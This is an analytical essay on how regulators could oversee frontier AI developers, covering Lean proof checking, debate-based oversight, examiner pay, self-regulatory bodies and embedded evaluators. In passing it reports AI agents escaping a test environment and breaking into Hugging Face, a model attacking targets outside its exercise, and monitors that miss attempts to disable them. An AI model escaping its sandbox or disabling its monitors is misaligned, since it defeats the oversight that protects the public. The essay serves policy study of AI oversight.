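A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that checking one takes no judgement. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. It works the same way whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI model. Mathematicians turned to such tools partly because human review had proved inadequate. After years of work, the referees of a leading journal could not certify Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most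 efficient way to pack spheres. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would reject any step that depended on it.

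The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement expresses what they meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would soon notice this mistake because no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, since a valid proof would exist and the kernel would accept it.

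Xena counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but an examiner might well have recorded the conjecture as "checked in Lean".

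A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such a mismatch quickly, but not always. In November, the start-up Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which had taken mathematicians tens of thousands of pages to prove. The definitions needed to understand the statement fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena says its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups involved, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

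A successful check also doesn't guarantee that the prose accompanying the code is correct. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and supplied both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the two did not correspond. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians may be happy with either proof, but the mismatch would be a bigger problem for a supervisor, whose staff would probably read the prose and be reassured by a check that didn't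 cover it.

The method worked better on a proof that nobody could read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code produced with the company's model Claude. He said they proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Alpöge's statement exactly matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. The checkers therefore didn't have to rely on the prover's account of what it had proved.

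They also took precautions against faults in the checking software, such as the serious bug that Lean's developers had found in the kernel that summer. They used several checkers written in different programming languages, and two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The checkers are much closer to Goldman's independent experts than to his guru and disciples.

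Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at a university in Montreal, believes results that have passed the proof checker Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He does not claim to know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He has a point, but a supervisor needs only good grounds to rely on a result, and a simple checker that many people have examined is a better authority than the company that wants approval.

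Lean began as a tool for verifying software, so a developer could in principle use it on the monitor that its model wrote. The developer might prove, for instance, that the program never deletes a log file, but nobody knows how to specify "catches dangerous behaviour" with the same precision. Reading a specification instead of the code would be much less work for examiners, though they would need to know exactly which failures they wanted to rule out. They would need to be just as exact when using cryptographic proofs about how a developer trained a model.

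### Debate before a weaker judge

Many of the questions a supervisor has to answer will never be stated formally. Scalable oversight, a group of methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system, is meant to handle these questions. Some methods break a hard question into easier ones, and others train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

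In a debate, the judge asks a question and two AI systems commit to different answers. They take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other's. The judge then decides who was right. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a judge has to decide how many prime numbers there are below a million, but has time to test only one number. Alice answers 78,498, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to split her total into 41,538 primes in the lower half of the range and 36,960 in the upper half. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that one, and they repeat this for about 20 rounds, until they are arguing over a single number. The judge then settles the dispute by checking whether that number is prime. If Alice's total was false, at least one half must be false at every stage, and Bob can always choose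 it. If her total was true, Bob ends up disputing a correct claim.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed how help from other parties can extend the range of problems a judge can settle. A judge limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can settle problems in P when working alone and problems in NP when one party offers evidence. With two opponents who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

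The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places the judge must inspect in the transcript can grow with only the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the problem's size therefore adds a roughly constant number of places to inspect, which makes the result especially attractive for a supervisor with few staff.

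These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The debaters have to find the best moves, the judge has to get the last small question right, and the debaters must really be opponents. The first assumption is especially hard to meet, because a dishonest debater might take a minute to make a claim whose flaw an honest opponent would need years to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with protocols that limit the work an honest debater has to do. Where such a protocol exists, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But someone has to find a protocol for the question being debated, and it is unclear whether one exists for questions such as whether a large program contains a hidden backdoor.

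### Experiments with people and models

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and answers the judge's questions. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which summarises all three. When Michael and colleagues used human consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had good reason to point out.

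Those studies give little evidence about how quickly oversight gets worse as the stronger side improves. Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with four games: the party game Mafia, debate, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured the gap between overseer and system in Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but that success fell in every game as the system grew stronger. That is discouraging for a supervisor whose abilities stay the same while developers' models improve. It is also worrying that debate did better than the search for backdoors, because the search is closer to what an examiner of AI-written code would have to do.

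There is still little evidence from human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) describes a test in which people judged which of two debaters was defending the correct answer to questions that required specialist knowledge of ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance alone (*p* = 0.028). The weaker AI models that also served as judges did not improve. People's accuracy on related subtopics went from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but with a *p*-value of 1.0, this is no real evidence that what they had learned carried over.

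Debate clearly helped in this experiment, but part of the gain came from correcting beliefs that had been less accurate than chance. The judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. More judges might help, and the researchers also tried groups of three to seven. If seven people were each right 57.6 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 66 per cent of the time. But people who have just watched the same persuasive debater are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable, and this finding is more useful to examiners because a supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest.

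The weakest judges may do better when models work towards agreement than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus, which a third model then judged. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average when the judge was weak, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with stronger judges. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two complex arguments. But the comparison used only one pair of expert models, neither of them recent. A consensus is also less reliable when the models are not independent, because two models with the same blind spot could easily agree on a wrong answer.

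A model's help can also mislead a judge. Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe as a challenge for scalable oversight. It cites a 2022 finding that people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. Other researchers have found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

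### When the judge is a supervisor

A supervisor normally hears only from the developer, which submits evidence and answers questions. This is close to the consultancy format, in which judges do worse than in debate. To get the benefit of debate, the supervisor would need an opponent with comparable ability and an incentive to find faults. Two copies of the developer's best model would not be enough, because both might have learned to protect the developer or each other, and neither would then raise the objection that mattered. The opponent would also need access to the developer's records, because it could not challenge test results that the developer had not disclosed.

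Debate looks most promising for the skill gap. A good opponent could point out that no test of the monitoring software included a model trying to switch it off, and the examiner could confirm this by reading the list of tests. For the capability gap, debate's success depends on whether the opponent can reduce the dispute to something the examiner can check as easily. A subtle flaw spread across thousands of lines of code may have no single part that looks wrong to a person.

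The experiments also use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could score the judges. But whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how much risk the public should bear, and neither debater can be simply right about that. Supervisors would do better to set debates on narrow factual points and decide about risk themselves. They would still have no answer key, so they would not learn how often their verdicts were wrong unless they mixed in some cases with known answers.

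Deadlines make the opponent's job harder. Under the theorems, the judge's inspection is short, but the opponent still has to find the flaw. SecureBio had only four business days for GPT-6 Astra, and an opponent with that little time might miss something it would have found in a month. Preparation can save time. The Riemann proof took about a day to check largely because mathematicians had already written the statement and built the tools. By contrast, OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof behind another recent claim, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, to a committee of five physicists. They want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it, so everyone else has to wait to see it.

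A supervisor that blocks a product will also usually have to give reasons that a court can review. American courts have long faced a version of this problem with scientific witnesses. From 1923 they asked whether a witness's method was generally accepted in its field. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have weighed several criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. Goldman notes that both of these make the judge rely on the opinions of other experts. Debate between AI systems is hardly a generally accepted method today, and a company's lawyers would ask about an error rate above 40 per cent.

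"The other model argued better" would therefore be a poor reason for blocking a release, even if it were good evidence. A supervisor could defend its decision more easily if it used the debate to find a specific fault, checked that fault itself and cited it. Often the debate will produce no such fault, only an argument that nobody has settled. An unsettled argument blocks the release if the law requires the developer to show that its system is safe, but not if the supervisor has to show that it is dangerous. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the Riemann Hypothesis, puts the burden on the claimant. It still listed the problem as unsolved the day after the Lean community certified the proof, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A developer with a finished model will press for an answer within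 weeks.

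## Hiring, borrowing and delegating expertise

If a supervisor has only weeks to answer a developer, it needs people who can judge the evidence as soon as it arrives. It can hire them, delegate the examination to a private body that pays better, or rely on evaluators from other organizations who work on site at the developer. Experts outside government are easier to pay but harder to keep independent of the companies.

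### Government pay

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. The ordinary pay scale for American civil servants ended at $195,200 in 2025, about a fifth of that. Britain's AI Security Institute pays well for a government body, but it advertised research jobs that year at no more than about £145,000.

In 2025 the British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work covered much more than frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American evaluator, had much less money. In 2024 Congress let its predecessor spend up to $10 million, enough to hire ten engineers at Thomas's benchmark, with nothing left for computers.

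A supervisor doesn't have to match a developer's best offer, because some people will take a large pay cut for interesting public work, as Wills hopes. The British institute found enough of them to catch GPT-6 Astra attacking targets outside its exercise. But supervision takes more people than testing. Placing ten resident examiners at each of five developers would require 50 specialists in addition to the supervisor's testers.

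Congress could also raise the limit on pay. It already lets the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, which are well above the ordinary federal scale. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an AI agency industry funding and freedom over hiring, but he points out that it doesn't pass laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. He is probably right about that, but doubling the limit seems more realistic and might be enough for researchers who have already made their money in industry. Many of them would first have to sell their shares in a developer, though.

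The Council on Foreign Relations proposes training new evaluators through scholarships that students repay with government service, as American intelligence agencies do. These scholarships would take years to produce experienced examiners. Until then, most recruits will come from AI developers and many will expect to return to them, so a supervisor would need rules on how soon examiners may join a company they have examined.

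### A self-regulatory organization

Thomas would avoid the pay limit with a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Thomas's proposal for AI, any American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The public agency would set and update this threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves.

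Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier version of the plan, gave each company its own seat. Thomas now wants the companies to elect their governors jointly, so that no single company can easily bend the rules in its favour. A new independent governor would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the agency could veto the choice.

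One group of the organization's staff would design tests, and another would examine developers' work, from how they select training data to how they monitor a model after release. Even a model that a company used only internally would have to pass. The organization could afford market salaries because it would collect a levy from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum for the levy, so a developer that disliked an examination could not punish the examiners by withholding money.

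Every rule would need the public agency's approval. The agency could also require the organization to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organization's response was inadequate. If the organization failed to enforce the rules, the agency could enforce them directly and penalize the organization.

The agency also needs experts to use these powers. Staff who can't tell a demanding test from a lenient one may well approve both. But reviewing one organization's tests takes fewer people than examining every developer, and Thomas would build the agency around the model evaluators the government already employs.

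The Cato Institute doubts that the public agency would stay small. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the Securities and Exchange Commission able to step in if needed. That proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the commission much more power over them. The courts are also pushing toward more public oversight. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the commission had reviewed the case. An order blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so judges would probably want a similar public review. The agency would then need many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

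The Cato Institute would instead put each of the specialised private bodies it proposes under an agency that already knows the field. The federal cybersecurity agency might oversee a body for cyber risks, and the health department might oversee one for biological risks. This is attractive for biology because the health department employs people who can tell whether a test makes sense. It helps less with the risk that developers lose control of a model, because no agency has long experience of regulating that risk.

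### Regulatory markets and licensed auditors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set an outcome and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The regulators would devise their own methods, and the government would check whether they are achieving the outcome and withdraw the licences of those that aren't.

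A government could limit self-driving cars to a certain number of serious crashes per million miles. Officials can count crashes without understanding the software, so a regulator that goes easy on its customers will soon have a bad record. This gets around the skill gap for harms that officials can count, but not for catastrophes that haven't happened yet. A company worried about a strict regulator could move to a lenient one, and both regulators might go years without a catastrophe on their records.

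Several laws and bills adopt the idea of licensed private checkers without relying on a full market. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC (2026) reports that Fathom helped draft parts of the Frontier Act, the federal bill that would require accredited evaluators. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such a system.

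In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The public can use a registry to see who the auditors are, but removing those who approve bad work requires a licensing power. Thomas would also license individuals. A developer's safety officer who signed off on a required evaluation would need a licence from the self-regulatory organization, and could lose it.

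Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California laws. Their support is a reason to look closely at who can take away a licence, though it doesn't show that the laws are weak, since companies may prefer predictable rules. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks government oversight is essential because evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might end up "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

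### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have delegated work to private experts for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet its rules. Boeing pays and supervises these employees. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of them while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX.

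Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

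In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this session, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

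The FAA had delegated this work partly because its staff lacked some of the skills, but delegation left it with a larger gap in information. Its engineers could have understood a ten-second delay if someone had told them about it. In 2020 Congress passed a law in response that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and forbids companies to interfere with that work. Thomas's design is safer than Boeing's arrangement here because the examiners would work for the self-regulatory organization. Borrowing developers' staff for the committees that draft the rules is the riskier part of his plan, since they would return to their employers afterwards.

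Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA itself estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### When examiners know and don't act

Silicon Valley Bank's failure is an even clearer case of examiners seeing a problem and acting too slowly. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning.

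Barr led the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, of its own supervision of the bank. He found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, which is partly a failure of skill. But in three successive yearly examinations they had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, and they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and supervisors were still preparing to lower its rating for interest-rate risk. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

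It's fairly easy to tell afterwards whether examiners missed a problem or the supervisor failed to act on it. If the examiners' files contain the warning, better examiners would have made little difference. A supervisor might pay an engineer $1 million a year to examine an AI developer, and the engineer might find on the first day that the developer's monitoring software misses attempts to disable it. But if the supervisor took six months to agree on a response, the developer might already have replaced the model.

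Deadlines would help more than salaries here. For example, a law could automatically delay a release if a serious finding was still open after 60 days, unless the head of the agency gave written reasons for allowing the release. Some findings would be mistaken, and developers would lose weeks of sales because of them. But a named official would have to decide whether to allow a release despite an open finding, whereas supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank could leave problems unresolved without anyone having to make a decision.

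### Evaluators who work inside developers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

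On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI promised its evaluators "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Later that month, the leading companies signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but didn't explain how it should work.

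Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture had bought in March. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them, 40 times what Congress allowed the American government's evaluators in 2024. According to Accenture, Faculty has tested models for leading AI developers, so there is little reason to doubt its competence.

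Faculty's independence is questionable because its parent, Accenture, has commercial ties to Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies have also had a partnership since 2025 to spread Anthropic's models among Accenture's clients, according to *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (ABC Money, 2026). A damning report from Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's business. Anthropic pays for the work directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

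METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. To protect secrets, the arrangement bars METR's other researchers from seeing what the team sees, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

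OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the research laboratories METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
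|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert control | Selected models, records and staff | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what employees say |
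| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI approves the evaluators | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will report which requests for further access the company refused. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, since Goodfire will help OpenAI watch and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

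Conversations with staff are one of the weakest points. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules make it harder for insiders to speak frankly to outside examiners, which Congress tried to make easier in aviation after the 737 MAX crashes. Some OpenAI staff may already be nervous, because two safety researchers dismissed in October said they lost their jobs over their contacts with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

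### Who decides what evaluators can publish

Both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, though Anthropic's position had softened within days. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could be valuable to another. But judging a risk often requires the same facts. For example, someone who doesn't know how much computing power a developer uses for a training run cannot easily tell how fast its models might improve.

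A METR report on Anthropic illustrates the problem. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders would have struggled to establish this, because the clearest evidence came from unreleased models. But according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

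The public therefore learned METR's conclusion without being able to check all the reasoning. A supervisor could solve much of this problem by requiring a complete copy of every evaluator's report and keeping any commercial secrets confidential, as bank supervisors already do. At OpenAI, the unredacted version of Transluce's report will go to a safety committee of the company's own foundation. The committee may take the report seriously, but it isn't a public authority.

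### Capture and its remedies

Regulatory capture occurs when the people who oversee an industry come to serve its interests. It can happen without bribery. An examiner may come to like the company staff who work nearby, hope for a job with them or spend too long hearing only their side. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI developers who pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

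Some critics think METR is already too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects above all to personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic could remove METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but has accepted free use of their models. Donors have committed about $71 million to METR in six months, so it can survive without developers' money, but it still depends on them for access.

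Unlike bank examiners, outside evaluators such as METR need to be invited back, and an investigation at OpenAI shows how this dependence can matter. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated there after the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

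Hughes proposes rotating lead examiners. Rotation works for banks because thousands of people know how to examine one. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them are already at Anthropic. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare developers, and such comparison is one of the main advantages of having a supervisor.

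**Independent majorities** on a board are useful but limited. FINRA counts governors as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member firm, even if they have friends at one or hope to work there. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and the board gradually loses sight of the public interest. Thomas would also let the industry governors block an independent candidate because he wants governors whom the industry respects, but companies could use this power to keep out their most effective critics.

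The evidence is best for changing **who chooses and pays the checker**. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that a factory met the legal limit when it didn't. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

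The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much the fixed fee alone achieved. The repeat measurements may have mattered most, and they are easier to do for smoke than for AI. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model breaks into a computer, but two honest teams might disagree about whether a developer monitors its models well enough. Even so, a supervisor could copy most of the scheme by collecting a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and paying them the same whatever they found. It would also need a legal right to send them in, because otherwise a developer could punish a critical evaluator by refusing access next time.

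### What better experts still couldn't check

Well-paid examiners reviewing the AI-written monitoring software would notice that nobody had tested whether a model could switch it off. Embedded evaluators might also hear informally that the monitor had failed last month. Paying examiners well and embedding evaluators would greatly narrow the skill and information gaps, and neither requires new science.

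Higher salaries, private regulators and embedded evaluators all rely on the same small group of people, and changing employers won't help those people tell whether the monitor's code hides a flaw. A licensed auditor can't provide an assurance that nobody knows how to produce, and an evaluator with full access to a company may find that none of its engineers knows how either.

A good reason to hire such experts, even where they can't answer the technical question, is that they can recognise when nobody can. An inexperienced examiner who doesn't understand the monitor may assume that someone at the company does, but an experienced one can establish that no one does and tell the supervisor, who can then limit what the company uses the software for.

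The investigators at OpenAI ran into this limit in August. They had so much material from the Hugging Face break-in that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said he lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents were doing and what their aims were when they worked together. More staff could have read more of the records themselves, but they might also have struggled to work out what the agents were trying to do.

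## Using AI tools to examine AI systems

Supervisors of AI developers will often have more records than their staff can read, as the investigators at OpenAI did. Bank supervisors already have a milder version of this problem.

Until February 2025, Michael Hsu headed the agency that supervises America's national banks. In an essay that July for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, he wrote that a team of up to a dozen people may spend six to twelve weeks on an examination, requesting information, working out what the bank's answers mean, following up, and drafting and redrafting a report. At the upper end, that is nearly three years of work for one person. Hsu says large banks are growing and changing much faster than the teams that supervise them, while the public tolerates fewer mistakes. AI developers change faster still, and might replace a model before a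 twelve-week examination of it ends.

Hsu proposes supervision at three levels of intensity. Software would check routine matters, such as whether a bank has the required documents. Staff would follow the bank continuously through its own risk reports and internal audits. They would save full examinations for higher risks, such as a bank whose figures differ from its peers'. At an AI developer, software could confirm that the company had run its required tests and kept its logs, freeing examiners to study the AI-written monitor. But continuous monitoring depends on what the firm reports about itself, so nothing would prompt examiners to look if the engineers left the monitor's failure out of the risk reports.

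### What financial supervisors let AI decide

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a tool called Heimdall that reads questionnaires from candidates for bank boards and flags possible problems. Another tool, Athena, searches and compares supervisory documents. People still decide whether a candidate is fit for the job.

Several authorities also use AI to check the decisions of banks' AI systems, according to FinTech Global's *Regulators’ AI tools face the accountability test*. The article relays the views of Sherlocq, a company that sells regulatory software, and names none of the authorities, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Authorities have an obvious reason to do this, since examiners can't read a million automated lending decisions. Sherlocq also warns that a model trained on past enforcement cases will concentrate scrutiny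 on areas regulators have already examined. Hardly any such cases exist for frontier AI.

Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre, would give software a larger role. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, he suggests connecting a supervisor's AI directly to a bank's to test how the bank's system would respond to different events. He also suggests automated facilities that might release money in a crisis, because banks' AI systems could start a run within minutes. Automated lending seems reasonable if lending too late would cost more than lending by mistake. Letting software block an AI model's release would be harder to justify, because waiting a few days for human review would usually do less harm than delaying crisis lending.

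Danielsson thinks authorities are right to worry that commercial AI systems would leak confidential data, but he doubts that most authorities could afford to build equally good systems themselves. He suggests working with local vendors, or having several authorities train a shared model without sharing their data. A supervisor of frontier developers also has the problem that the firms it examines make the best tools.

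### An examination step by step

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether the AI-written monitor works. Its examiners start by collecting the code, logs, test transcripts and internal messages. People have to decide what to request, and no tool can make up for a bad choice. The examiners should also check that the records are complete, for instance by looking in the logs for some events they know took place.

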